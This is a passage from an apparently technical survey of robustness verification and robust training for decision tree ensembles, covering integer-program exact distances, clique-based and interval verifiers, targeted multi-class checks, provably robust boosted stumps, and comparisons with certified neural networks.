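Listing the regions is impossible for a real ensemble. Even with a single threshold per pixel, a 784-pixel digit would have 2⁷⁸⁴ of them.

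### Exact distances from an integer program

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that the problem is NP-complete for trees. Like the later proof for ReLU networks, theirs translates 3-SAT formulas into classifiers. Each clause becomes a small tree that tests the clause's three variables in turn, with a variable counting as true if its pixel is above 0.5. Exactly one path through the tree makes the clause false, and its leaf gets the value −n, where n is the number of clauses. All other leaves get +1.

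If an assignment satisfies every clause, the sum is n. If any clause is false, the sum is at most −n + (n − 1) = −1. Anyone who can tell whether the ensemble ever produces a positive sum can therefore solve 3-SAT. This construction has no perturbation budget, so it is hard even to tell whether any input receives the other label.

Kantchelian and colleagues nevertheless computed r* for real ensembles, with a mixed-integer linear program. Such a program minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, and some of its variables must be whole numbers. For an l∞ attacker, the translation works as follows:

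1. Each threshold test gets a variable that is 1 if the altered image passes the test and 0 if it fails. Tests on the same pixel must agree. An image with a ≤ 0.45 also has a ≤ 0.55, so the variable for 0.45 can be at most as large as the one for 0.55.
2. Each leaf gets a variable that is 1 if the altered image ends there. The leaf variables of a tree add up to 1, and further constraints tie each leaf to the tests on its path.
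3. The leaf values, multiplied by their variables, must add up to the wrong sign.
4. One more variable, t, must be at least as large as the change each pixel needs to reach its new interval. The solver makes t as small as possible.

The smallest t is r*, and the solution includes the altered image, so the program provides both an attack and a proof. With a different objective, it can minimize the l2 norm, the sum of all changes, or the number of changed pixels.

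Kantchelian and colleagues tested how well seven kinds of classifier could tell handwritten 2s from 6s. The boosted trees and the random forest misclassified only 0.25% and 0.20% of test images, but they were the easiest to fool under every distance measure tested. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples in deep networks on near-linearity, but that cannot be the only cause, because trees are extremely non-linear.

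The comparison with the neural network was not quite even, because the network's distances came from a gradient attack and may be too large, while the trees' distances were exact. However, the trees also did worse than linear classifiers whose distances were exact.

The program can take a very long time on difficult models. Kantchelian and colleagues also trained boosted trees on adversarial examples, and on these trees the solver was still working on one image after a day on a six-core machine.

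### Leaf boxes and the single tree

Chen and colleagues looked for faster methods and began with a single tree, for which the exact answer is easy to compute. For one tree, r* is the distance from the image to the nearest leaf box with a wrong label. Traversing the tree from the root finds all the boxes. The root's box is the whole input space, and each test splits the current box in two along one pixel, with one part for each child.

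The l∞ distance from an image to a box is the largest change any single pixel needs for the image to reach the box. A pixel already within the box's range for it needs no change, and any other pixel must move to the nearest end of its range. For example, if a leaf requires pixel 1 to be above 0.7 and pixel 2 to be at most 0.4, and an image has both at 0.5, the pixels must change by 0.2 and 0.1, so the leaf is at distance 0.2.

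For a tree with n nodes and an image with d pixels, checking every leaf this way takes time proportional to nd. Updating the distance while walking down the tree reduces the time to proportional to n.

### Why overlapping boxes form cliques

An ensemble sends each image to one leaf in every tree. An attacker wants the worst leaf in each tree, but a single image must reach all of them, so the boxes of inputs that lead to those leaves must share a point within the allowed distance of the original image.

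Chen and colleagues turn this into a graph problem. Every leaf whose box meets the l∞ ball around the image becomes a node, and an edge joins two leaves if their boxes overlap. Boxes in the same tree never overlap, so edges only join leaves from different trees. A clique is a set of nodes that are all joined to each other, so with K trees, a clique of K nodes contains one leaf from each tree.

If boxes with sides parallel to the axes all overlap in pairs, they share a common point. This isn't true of shapes in general. Three thin strips laid out as a triangle cross each other in pairs, but no point lies on all three. Along any one pixel's axis, each box covers an interval. Every other interval overlaps the one that starts furthest to the right, and therefore ends to the right of its starting point. The values just above that starting point belong to all the intervals. Choosing such a value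 for each pixel gives a point that lies in every box.

The l∞ ball is itself a box, so the argument covers it too. If every two of K boxes overlap and each one meets the ball, some point within the budget lies in all of them. This can fail for an l2 ball, which can meet two overlapping boxes and still miss the region where they overlap.

Each clique of K leaves therefore corresponds to something the attacker can actually do, and the classifier is robust on the image at ε exactly when no such clique has a positive sum. Finding out takes time

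min{O(nᴷ), O((2Kn)ᵈ)},

where n is now the largest number of leaves per tree. The first term counts every way of picking one leaf per tree. The second comes from a known limit on the number of maximal cliques among boxes in d dimensions. For 200 trees with 256 leaves each and only two features, the second term is about 10¹⁰, which a computer can handle, while the first is 256²⁰⁰. With a fixed number of features, exact verification thus takes polynomial time. For digits with 784 pixels, both terms are astronomically large.

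### A bound that tightens level by level

For large ensembles, Chen and colleagues settle for an upper limit on the sum an attacker can reach. If the limit is negative, the image is certified. The simplest limit is the sum of each tree's worst reachable leaf value, computed without checking whether the leaves' boxes overlap.

In the example, with a budget of 0.05, the value of a can range from 0.45 to 0.55. Tree 2 can then give +0.8, but tree 1 still gives −1.0 and tree 3 still gives −0.3, so the limit is −0.5 and the image is certified. Just above 0.05, tree 1 can give +0.4, so the limit rises to 0.4 + 0.8 − 0.3 = +0.9 and the proof fails. The simple bound therefore certifies a radius of only 0.05, a third of the true value.

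The limit is too high because it adds +0.4 from tree 1, which requires a > 0.55, to +0.8 from tree 2, which requires a ≤ 0.45. Merging the two trees removes this combination. The method lists all overlapping pairs of their leaves and treats each pair as a single leaf, whose box is the overlap and whose value is the sum:

| Merged leaf | Value |
|---|---|
| a ≤ 0.45 | −0.2 |
| 0.45 < a ≤ 0.55 | −1.5 |
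| a > 0.55 | −0.1 |

The worst value is now −0.1. Adding −0.3 from tree 3 gives a limit of −0.4, which holds until b can rise above 0.65. Tree 3 then gives +0.9, and the limit becomes +0.8. The merged bound certifies 0.15, exactly r*.

With more trees, the method merges them in small groups, usually of two to four, then repeats the process on the merged trees. Stopping at any level gives a valid certificate, and continuing until one group is left gives the exact answer. In tests on a 20-tree ensemble, the bound rose to the exact value as the number of levels grew. The last levels take exponential time, so in practice one stops early.

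A refinement also uses some of the overlaps between groups. It arranges the groups in a row and uses dynamic programming to find the path with the highest sum, moving only between leaves that overlap. In the example, this gives the exact answer without merging if trees 1 and 2 are neighbours. If tree 3 is between them, the method never checks the two conflicting leaves against each other, and the bound returns to 0.05.

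This verification checks only whether an image is robust at one ε. To find the largest certified radius, Chen and colleagues ran a binary search with ten steps per image.

### How far off the attack was

Chen and colleagues compared three average distances on the same classifiers: the size of the changes an attack found, the exact r* from the integer program, and their own certified bound without dynamic programming. The robust classifiers come from a training method that accounts for worst-case changes when choosing each split.

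| Classifier | Attack | Exact r* | Certified bound | Attack ÷ exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 vs 6, standard | 0.152 | 0.057 | 0.046 | 2.7 |
| MNIST, 2 vs 6, robust | 0.397 | 0.313 | 0.308 | 1.3 |
| MNIST, ten classes, standard | 0.070 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 6.4 |
| MNIST, ten classes, robust | 0.367 | 0.264 | 0.253 | 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, standard | 0.048 | 0.014 | 0.012 | 3.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, robust | 0.153 | 0.091 | 0.071 | 1.7 |

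The averages are over 500 images, except for the exact values in the last four rows, which are over 50 because the integer program was slow. The ratios in those rows are therefore less precise.

In the first row, the attack needed an average change of 39 grey levels to fool the classifier, while the closest adversarial examples were about 15 levels away. The certified bound of 12 levels was much closer to that distance. On the standard ten-class classifier, the attack needed 18 levels, while the closest adversarial examples were about 3 levels away.

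These errors also distort comparisons between classifiers. Robust training made the ten-class digit classifier 24 times as robust by the exact values, but only about 5 times as robust by the attack's estimates. The attack's estimates also ranked the standard digit classifier as more robust than the standard ten-class clothing classifier. The exact values (0.011 for digits and 0.014 for clothing) and the certified bounds (0.011 and 0.012) show the reverse, though by small margins.

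The attack in this comparison uses only the classifier's predicted labels. The two-pixel example shows how it can overestimate r*. Suppose it starts from a misclassified image with a = 0.6 and b = 1.0 and moves in a straight line towards the original. The error disappears when a reaches 0.55, while b is still 0.75. The attack reports a distance of 0.25, although r* is 0.15. Trying other directions would help, but a 784-pixel image has a great many of them.

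The gap is therefore specific to this attack. An attacker who has the trees can read off the thresholds, and the integer program finds the closest adversarial example when it has time to finish. The gap also depends on the size of the problem. On a medical dataset with ten features and an ensemble of four trees, the same attack came within about 5% of the exact value. Someone who sees only the attack's results cannot tell whether they are close to the exact value.

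Adversarial examples for a given ensemble often change the same pixels. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, generated 10,000 of them for a digit classifier, and fewer than 10% of the pixels changed in more than 5% of the examples. They made later searches 7.7 times faster on average by first allowing changes only to the pixels that earlier examples had altered most often. Any adversarial example this restricted search finds is genuine, but if it finds none, the search has to be repeated with every pixel free to change to prove that none exists.

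### Speed and certified accuracy

For the robust ten-class digit classifier, which has 200 trees, computing the certified bound took 12.6 seconds per image, including all ten steps of the binary search. The integer program took about 10 minutes per image. At these rates, the full test set of 10,000 images would take 35 hours with the certified bound and 71 days with the integer program. Chen and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 78% at ε = 0.2, or 51 grey levels. The classifier labels 98.0% of unaltered images correctly, so up to 20% of the test images are classified correctly but not certified at this ε.

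Across nine datasets and both kinds of training, the method was between 3 and 3,000 times faster than the integer program, and its average bound was between 66% and 100% of the exact value. A more obvious shortcut is to let the integer program's yes-or-no variables take fractional values. The solver still returns a valid lower bound, but for the robust digit classifier that bound was only 0.019, much worse than the method's, and took 515 seconds per image to compute.

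With dynamic programming, the average bound for the same classifier rose from 0.253 to 0.264, equal to the exact average. This match does not show that every bound is exact, because the two averages come from 500 and 50 images. The version with dynamic programming was also faster here, taking 7.7 seconds, because it needed one level of merging instead of two.

The allowed set can be any box, not just a ball. Chen and colleagues let one pixel take any value from 0 to 1 while holding the others fixed, and mapped the pixels that could never change the decision on their own. Slightly altering some single pixels could change the standard classifier's decision, but the robust classifier was much less sensitive to such changes.

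In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) consider all possible inputs rather than starting from a particular image. They count the regions in which changing a few chosen features can move the output by more than a set amount. Finding one such region is NP-hard, and counting them is harder still, so their tool gives an approximate count with a stated error and confidence. They tested it on ensembles of 10 to 100 trees with depths of 3 to 6.

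### Verification by logic: VeriGB

*Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) uses a general-purpose satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver for the whole problem. Such a solver takes a logical formula that may contain linear arithmetic, and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. The paper's tool, VeriGB, writes each leaf as a statement that all tests on its path hold and that the tree outputs the leaf's value. It joins the leaves of a tree with "or" and the trees with "and", then adds the conditions that no pixel value changes by more than ε and that the predicted class is different. Values that satisfy the formula are an adversarial example, and a proof that none exist is a certificate.

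Before solving, VeriGB deletes every leaf that no perturbation within the given ε can reach. It checks each rival class separately so that the checks can run in parallel. Einziger and colleagues describe their work as the first to verify gradient boosted models, although the integer program from 2015 already gave exact answers for such models.

They tested 200 MNIST training images, with a limit of 10 minutes each. At a budget of a single grey level, some of the results were:

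| Depth | Trees | Clean accuracy | Proved stable | Adversarial example found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 94.4% | 39.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 50 | 96.4% | 53.5% | 40.5% | 6% |
| 8 | 100 | 97.0% | 29% | 29.5% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 100 | 97.3% | 15% | 25% | 60% |

For the most accurate model, the true share of stable images could be anywhere from 15% to 75%. For the model with 50 trees of depth 8, the proved share rose from 40% at 3 grey levels to 42.5% at 5, although any image that is stable at 5 must also be stable at 3. The solver presumably ran out of time at 3 grey levels on some images that it managed to prove stable at 5.

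Verification was easier on a dataset of German traffic signs with 43 classes. VeriGB timed out on only about 1% of images, even for large models, and proved 78% to 88% of images stable.

Among digit classifiers with nearly the same accuracy, those with shallower trees were more robust. For a model with 100 trees of depth 4, VeriGB proved 53% of images stable when each pixel changed by at most one grey level. For a model with 18 trees of depth 20, it proved 27.5% stable and found adversarial examples for all the rest, so the time limit does not explain the difference. A classifier's confidence was a poor guide to its robustness. One model classified a "1" correctly with 95% probability, but after a change of at most 3 grey levels per pixel, it classified the same digit as a "7" with 90% probability.

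### Verification by intervals: SILVA

*Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2020) uses a method from software verification. Abstract interpretation runs a program on a description of a whole set of inputs rather than a single input, and produces a result that covers every possible output for that set. Interval bounds for neural networks follow the same idea. The paper's tool, SILVA, describes the set of inputs as a box, which is an interval for each input feature.

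SILVA finds the leaves that inputs in the box can reach in each tree and computes a range of possible scores for every class. It rules out any class whose highest possible score is below another class's lowest. If four classes have the ranges 4–6, 0–2, 5–7 and 1–4, only the first and third can have the highest score. SILVA certifies the image when only the original prediction is left.

If several classes remain, the ranges may be too wide, and SILVA can then split the box along the trees' thresholds. In the two-pixel example with ε = 0.1, the computed range of the sum is −1.8 to +0.9, which includes both signs and so doesn't determine the class. Splitting the box at a = 0.55 shows that the sum is negative throughout the box. In the lower part, tree 1 gives −1.0 and the sum is at most −0.5. In the upper part, trees 1 and 2 give +0.4 and −0.5, and the sum is −0.4.

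A box represents single-pixel tests such as a ≤ 0.55 exactly, so splitting loses no information and the method is complete. Once each tree has only one reachable leaf, the scores are exact, and if the result is wrong, every image in the box is an adversarial example. SILVA can return such a box to the user. Ranzato and Zanella show a "7" for which changes of one grey level led a forest of 100 trees, each up to 100 levels deep, to give 2 and 7 the same score. Their definition counts such a tie as unstable.

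SILVA and VeriGB can both give exact answers. VeriGB translates the trees into a general language for an SMT solver, whereas SILVA works on the trees directly. SILVA's framework also allows shapes other than boxes, which makes it possible to verify trees whose tests combine several pixels. According to *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Cascioli and Davis, 2024), the SMT approach tends to be much slower than integer programming and is therefore less relevant in practice.

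Larger ensembles quickly become harder to verify with any tool. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) found that its integer program's running time grew exponentially with model size. Boosted ensembles seemed easier to verify than random forests, but they were also less robust. Part of the difference in time may be due to the depth and number of trees.

### Targeted attacks with more than two classes

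Most of these methods start with the two-class case. For ten digits, Chen and colleagues compare the correct class with each rival separately. They combine the trees of both classes, flip the signs of one class's leaf values so that a positive sum means an error, and verify the result as a two-class ensemble. The certified radius is the smallest of the nine radii this produces.

Devos and colleagues proved that this reduction can fail for a targeted attack, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. They give a random forest with three classes, numbered 0 to 2, that takes a person's age, height and body mass index (BMI). Class 0 wins only if it beats both rivals on the same input. These are the vote counts for three inputs:

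| Age | Height | BMI | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 175 | 20 | 15 | 6 | 18 |
| 32 | 201 | 20 | 16 | 20 | 8 |
| 51 | 204 | 20 | 18 | 19 | 13 |

Class 0 beats class 1 in the first row and class 2 in the second, so a verifier that checks the pairs separately finds that class 0 can beat each rival. But class 0 never wins, because it beats class 1 only at heights below 200 and class 2 only at heights of 200 or more. It comes closest to winning in the third row, where it is one vote short.

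The warning in the paper's abstract that the usual strategy "can yield incorrect results" does not apply to ordinary robustness certificates, including the ten-class results of Chen and colleagues. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong answer. Once some rival class outscores the correct one, the answer is wrong, even if a third class scores higher still. Einziger and colleagues derive this equivalence to justify their separate checks.

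Even for targeted attacks, the reduction to pairs of classes never gives a false proof of robustness. If the target class can't outscore one of its rivals anywhere in the ball, the classifier can't choose it there, so a single pair is enough for a proof. The result is inconclusive only when the target can outscore each rival separately but none of the inputs found makes it outscore all of them at once.

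Devos and colleagues measured how often this happens. For digits and a budget of 0.04, the pairs left 9% of targeted problems undecided for boosted trees and 18% for random forests. Across six real datasets, the share ranged from 7% to 30%. They call all of these incorrect results, but someone relying on the pairs would report a non-existent attack only where the target is unreachable. For digits, that was 7% of problems for random forests and, after rounding, 0% for boosted trees.

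Their repair is to consider all the classes at once. It builds on Veritas, a verifier from Devos, Meert and Davis (2021), *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, which searches the graph of overlapping leaves one tree at a time. The new version looks for the input that maximises

(target's score) − (highest score of any other class).

At each stage, the search has fixed a leaf in some of the trees. For the remaining trees, it uses the highest reachable leaf value for the target and, separately, the lowest reachable value for each rival. The resulting estimate is never too low, so the search can extend the partial choice with the highest estimate first and still find the true maximum, given enough time and memory. In the three-class example the maximum is −1, which proves that no input is classified as class 0.

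The same search can also minimise the correct class's lead over its strongest rival. If the minimum is positive, no targeted or untargeted attack within the budget succeeds, so one search replaces the separate checks.

With boosted trees, considering all classes takes longer than considering a pair, because each class has its own set of trees. With ten trees per class, a pair of digits involves 20 trees and the full problem involves 100. The average time per targeted problem rose from under 0.01 seconds for pairs to 0.84 seconds for the full problem. In a random forest all classes share the same trees, and the average times were similar, at 1.13 seconds for pairs and 1.09 for the full problem. Devos and colleagues chose ensembles small enough to avoid time-outs, so these times are weak evidence of how long verification would take for ensembles with hundreds of deep trees.

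## Training trees to be provably robust, and how they compare with networks

Ordinary training builds a decision tree from the root down. At each node, it tries every pixel and every threshold between two neighbouring training values, and keeps the split that best separates the classes. A split's score depends only on which side of the threshold each training image falls, not on how far away it is. A split can therefore score well even when a tiny change to that pixel would move most of the images across the threshold.

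Suppose a node holds five 2s and five 6s, and the attacker may change each pixel by ε = 0.1. Training can split on pixel a or on pixel b, both at 0.5:

| | Split on a | Split on b |
|---|---|---|
| Images at or below 0.5 | four 2s, two 6s | four 2s, one 6 |
| Images above 0.5 | one 2, three 6s | one 2, four 6s |
| Distance from the threshold | at least 0.2 | at most 0.05 |
| Information gain | 0.12 bits | 0.28 bits |
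| Accuracy on clean images | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy under attack | 70% | 0% |

Information gain, a common score for splits, measures how much an image's side of the split reveals about its class. Ordinary training chooses pixel b because it splits the classes more cleanly, even though an attacker can push every image across its threshold. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the same problem with a drawing of ten points, and the accuracies above match those in the paper.

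### Scoring a split by its worst case

Their remedy is to score each split as if an attacker had already altered the training images. The attacker can move an image to the other side of a split only if the tested pixel is within ε of the threshold. The robust score of a split is the lowest score the attacker can cause by choosing a side for each of these images, and training keeps the split with the highest robust score. Largely the same team built the clique-based verifier and tested it on robust classifiers trained with this method.

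With m images near the threshold, the attacker has 2ᵐ choices, and finding the worst one is NP-hard in general. Training would have to do so for every candidate split. At the root of a tree for MNIST, that means up to 255 thresholds for each of 784 pixels, or about 200,000 candidates. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues therefore check only four cases and take the lowest score:

- no image moves
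- all the images near the threshold go left
- all of them go right
- each of them switches sides

This takes constant time per candidate. In the example, the four scores for pixel b are 0.28, 0, 0 and 0.28, so its robust score is 0. Pixel a has no images near its threshold, so it keeps its score of 0.12 and is chosen. For single trees scored by information gain, the shortcut instead moves images so that the left branch receives as close to the same fraction of each class as possible, which makes the split uninformative.

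Checking only four of the 2ᵐ cases can miss the worst one, so the robust score may be too high. The score also assumes that the leaf labels can be chosen after the attack. When every image switches sides on pixel b, the score stays at 0.28 because training could swap the labels of the two leaves. But a real attacker acts after the labels are fixed, and can reduce accuracy to 0% by moving only the eight correctly classified images. Robust splitting is a sensible way to choose splits, but it doesn't guarantee robustness, so a verifier has to check the finished ensemble.

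In exact measurements with the integer program, the method did increase the average r*:

| Data | Model | Clean accuracy, ordinary / robust | Average exact r*, ordinary / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | single tree | 94.2% / 94.8% | 0.173 / 0.463 |
| Diabetes | single tree | 74.7% / 68.8% | 0.060 / 0.203 |
| MNIST, 2 vs 6 | 1,000 boosted trees | 99.8% / 99.7% | 0.064 / 0.315 |
| RNA sequences | 80 boosted trees | 96.5% / 88.0% | 0.034 / 0.054 |

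Robustness on the digits rose by nearly a factor of five with almost no loss of accuracy, while the RNA classifier's robustness rose by a factor of 1.6 and its accuracy fell by 8.5 points. Digits are an easy case because most of their pixels are fully black or fully white, so few images fall close to a threshold near the middle.

Chen and colleagues also suggest why adversarial training had worked poorly on boosted trees. Kantchelian and colleagues had added new adversarial examples at each round of boosting, but boosting never revises earlier trees, so the fragile trees from the first rounds stay in the final ensemble. A network, by contrast, can adjust all its weights in response to each new example.

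### Stumps, where the worst case is exact

In *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) fix the leaf values first and then let the attacker respond, as in a real attack. They start with stumps, which are trees with a single test.

Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let F(x) be the sum of all the stumps' values. The classifier is right when the margin yF(x) is positive. Each stump tests one pixel, so one can group the stumps by pixel and write F as a sum of functions Fₖ, each of which depends only on pixel k. An l∞ budget gives every pixel its own allowance of ε, whatever happens to the others. The attacker can therefore minimise each part separately:

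min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of yF(x + δ) = Σₖ min over |δₖ| ≤ ε of yFₖ(xₖ + δₖ).

Each Fₖ is constant between neighbouring thresholds, so a program can sort the thresholds and check every interval the perturbation can reach. With T stumps, this takes time proportional to T log T, and the result is exact.

The three trees in the previous section's example are all stumps. The image's correct label is −1, and its clean margin is 1.8. At ε = 0.1, the two stumps that test pixel a together contribute at least 0.1 to the margin, and the stump that tests pixel b contributes 0.3. The worst-case margin is therefore 0.4, which proves the image robust.

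Training minimises a loss that falls as the margin grows, here exp(−yF(x)). Within the ball, the loss is largest where the margin is smallest, so the worst-case loss can also be computed exactly. In the example it is exp(−0.4) = 0.67, compared with 0.17 on the clean image.

Now add a stump that tests pixel j. It gives w below its threshold and w + v above it. For one training image, the new worst-case margin is

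C + yw + min(h₁, h₂ + yv).

C is the worst-case contribution of all the other pixels. h₁ and h₂ are the lowest contributions of the existing stumps on pixel j when the attacker leaves it below and above the new threshold, respectively. If the attacker can reach only one side, only that term counts. None of these three numbers depends on w or v, so the margin is the smaller of two linear functions of w and v, which makes it concave. A decreasing convex loss of a concave function is convex, and so is the sum over all training images. A simple numerical search therefore finds the best w and v for each threshold. Repeating this for every threshold and pixel gives the best stump to add, but boosting adds stumps one at a time and may miss the best overall ensemble.

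### Deeper trees and an upper bound on the loss

A deeper tree tests several pixels, so the sum no longer splits by pixel. Andriushchenko and Hein split it by tree instead. Under any particular change δ, each tree contributes at least its own minimum over the ball, and so

min over δ of Σₜ yfₜ(x + δ) ≥ Σₜ min over δ of yfₜ(x + δ).

The right-hand side is the simple bound that the clique-based method starts from, before it merges any trees. Because the loss decreases with the margin, a lower bound on the margin gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. For the three stumps at ε = 0.1, the tree-by-tree bound on the margin is −0.4 − 0.8 + 0.3 = −0.9. This gives a bound on the loss of exp(0.9) = 2.46, far above the true worst-case loss of 0.67.

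During training, the program stores this total for every image and adds the new tree's minimum to it. It builds the tree greedily, node by node. An image near a threshold counts on both sides, and the fit at each node is again a convex problem. A split that helps at its own node can still make the whole tree worse, because the minimum for an image near a threshold also depends on leaves in other branches. The program therefore prunes the finished tree from the bottom up, after which each new tree lowers the bound. In the worst case, the computation grows with the square of the number of training images, n, compared with n log n for ordinary boosting.

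The bound is loose on ordinary trees and nearly exact on trees trained to minimise it, much as interval training makes interval bounds tight for networks. For 2s and 6s at ε = 0.3, with boosted trees, the errors were:

| Training | Clean error | Exact robust error | Tree-by-tree bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.4% | 89.6% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 2.3% | 15.1% | 15.9% |
| Robust splitting | 0.5% | 6.9% | not given |
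| Minimising the bound | 0.7% | 3.8% | 4.1% |

Robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy.

Adversarial training does worst of the three defences here, whereas for networks it usually gives better accuracy under attack than certified training does. Andriushchenko and Hein argue that minimising a tight upper bound makes more sense than minimising the lower bound that an attack provides. They also leave open the possibility that adversarial training may not suit models built in stages.

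Adversarial training used an attack that changes random sets of pixels by the full perturbation budget and keeps each change that lowers the margin. On the robust trees, the attack found an error very close to the exact value. On ordinary trees that separate 1s from 5s, it found an error of 59.1% when the exact value was 90.7%. Its success on the robust trees therefore did not show how many adversarial examples it would miss on other models.

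The robustness comes from where the trees learn to place their thresholds. Over 80% of MNIST pixel values are 0 or 1. Ordinary trees put most of their thresholds close to those two values, so a small change to a pixel can cross them. The robust trees put almost all of theirs between 0.3 and 0.7. At ε = 0.3, a black pixel can rise only to 0.3 and a white one can fall only to 0.7, so neither can cross a threshold in that range.

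### Why other norms are harder

The exact calculation for stumps depends on the l∞ norm. With an l1 or l2 budget, changing one pixel leaves less for the rest, and the attacker has to choose. Suppose the l1 budget is 0.30 and three thresholds are within reach:

| Threshold | Cost of crossing it | Reduction in margin |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.20 | 1.1 |
| C | 0.25 | 1.6 |

C gives the most per unit of budget, but crossing it leaves the attacker too little to cross A or B. Crossing A and B instead gives 1.7, which is better. An l∞ attacker with the same budget would cross all three.

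Verifying an ensemble of stumps against a limited perturbation budget is a knapsack problem, where the goal is to pack the most valuable items under a weight limit. *On l_p-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows how to turn any knapsack problem into a set of stumps, which proves that exact verification of stumps is NP-complete for every l_p norm with p above 0 and below infinity. If the budget limits the number of changed pixels (the l0 case), the problem is easy, because it is enough to rank the pixels by the most damage each can do and take the worst ones. A single tree is easy to verify in any of these norms, while an ensemble of deeper trees is hard to verify in all of them.

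For the hard cases, Wang and colleagues divide the attacker's budget into small steps and fill in a table of the lowest score reachable with each amount. They round in the attacker's favour, so the certificate remains valid. For l1 attacks on an ensemble of 20 stumps that separates 2s from 6s, this method gave a certified error of 9.69%. The integer program took 82 times as long to find the exact value, 9.64%.

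They also tested the same ensemble, trained for l∞ robustness, against an attacker who could set one pixel to any value, and the exact error was 26.43%. For a breast cancer classifier with ten features, changing a single feature raised the error to 95.62%. As with networks, robustness in one norm does not carry over to another, so Wang and colleagues use their bound to train stumps and trees directly for the other norms.

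### Trees and networks on the same images

Andriushchenko and Hein compare their trees with certified convolutional networks (the standard design for images) published in 2018 and 2019. All figures in the table below are errors at the same l∞ budget, and each network row is labelled by training method. For a network, the true robust error lies between the values in the last two columns.

| Dataset and ε | Classifier | Clean error | Error under attack (lower bound) | Certified error (upper bound) |
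|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Network, linear relaxation | 13.52% | 26.16% | 26.92% |
| | Network, stable ReLUs | 2.67% | 7.95% | 19.32% |
| | Boosted trees | 2.68% | 12.46% (exact) | 12.46% (exact) |
| | Network, interval training | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.05% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Network, linear relaxation | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| | Network, large linear regions | 14.50% | 26.60% | 30.70% |
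| | Boosted trees | 14.15% | 23.17% (exact) | 23.17% (exact) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Network, stable ReLUs | 59.55% | 73.22% | 79.73% |
| | Network, linear relaxation | 71.33% | not given | 78.22% |
| | Boosted trees | 58.46% | 74.69% (exact) | 74.69% (exact) |
| | Network, learned verifier | 59.38% | 67.68% | 70.79% |
| | Network, interval training | 50.51% | 65.23% | 67.96% |

The exact tree figures for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST come from the integer program, which took 5.5 and 3.3 days respectively. The tree-by-tree method took less than five seconds per test set, but it gave looser upper bounds on the error, 15.8% and 25.9%. For CIFAR-10, the lower and upper bounds are equal, so that figure is also exact.

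On Fashion-MNIST, the trees are more robust than both networks, because attacks broke more images on the networks than any attack could break on the trees. By the same test, the interval-trained network is more robust than the trees on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The comparison with the stable-ReLU network is undecided on those two datasets. On MNIST, that network's true error could be from 7.95% to 19.32%, and the trees' 12.46% falls inside that range. Part of the trees' advantage in certified error may therefore come from being easier to verify.

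The trees also did much better than ensembles trained by robust splitting, whose exact errors at the same budgets were 31.2% on MNIST and 65.1% on Fashion-MNIST. Those ensembles had trees of depth 8, compared with up to 30 here, which probably explains part of the difference.

From these results, Andriushchenko and Hein concluded that, at large budgets, certified training restricted networks so heavily that they performed about as well as simple trees looking at single pixels. That was a fair description of most networks in the table, but not of the interval-trained one on MNIST. The best network's lead over these trees in certified error has since grown from 4.4 to 6.4 points on MNIST and from 6.7 to 15.1 points on CIFAR-10. On MNIST at 0.3, AD-CERT, the distillation method from 2026, has a certified error of 6.02% and a clean error of 1.15%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SortNet has a certified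 error of 59.61% and a clean error of 45.16%.

But that compares recent networks with trees from 2019, and newer trees might do better. The later work by Wang and colleagues does not show whether they do, because its verification tests on images used only pairs of classes.

### Why trees lag on photographs

On CIFAR-10, the trees' main problem is accuracy on clean images. They misclassify 58.46% of them, 8 points more than the interval-trained network, and this gap is larger than the gap in certified error. An attacker can cause errors on 39% of the images that the trees classify correctly, compared with at most 35% for the network.

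A tree that tests single pixels cannot recognise an object that has moved unless it has learned separate tests for the new position. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so it can detect a wheel or an ear wherever it appears. The tree's weakness is less apparent on the MNIST collections, where digits and clothes are centred and similar in size, than on photographs, where animals and vehicles vary in position, angle and background. Andriushchenko and Hein added copies of the training images shifted by one pixel, which helps only with very small movements.

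They saw the same weakness in a classifier that performed well. Ordinary boosted trees distinguished two German traffic signs with an error below 1% while using only a few pixels. Shifting the signs by several pixels would, they say, completely ruin that performance. An l∞ certificate would not reveal the problem, since even a small shift can change individual pixels by far more than 8/255.

### Robust tree training in 2025

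A study from July 2025, *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, compares eight training methods on six datasets, none of which contains images. They cover subjects such as wine, credit, income, malware and payment fraud. For each dataset, the study sets ε so that attacks should succeed on about 10% of the inputs that an ordinary random forest classifies correctly. The resulting budgets range from 0.06 for credit data to 0.00015 for fraud. On the fraud data, the median results over seven runs were:

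| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (exact) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | 77% | 10% | 0.3 s |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 76% | 3% | 2.2 s |
| Random forest, Groot | 77% | 76% | 2.5 s |
| Random forest, robust splitting | 76% | 73% | 2.2 s |
| Boosted trees, robust splitting | 74% | 41% | 3.1 s |
| Boosted stumps, Andriushchenko and Hein | 78% | 78% | 2,823 s |

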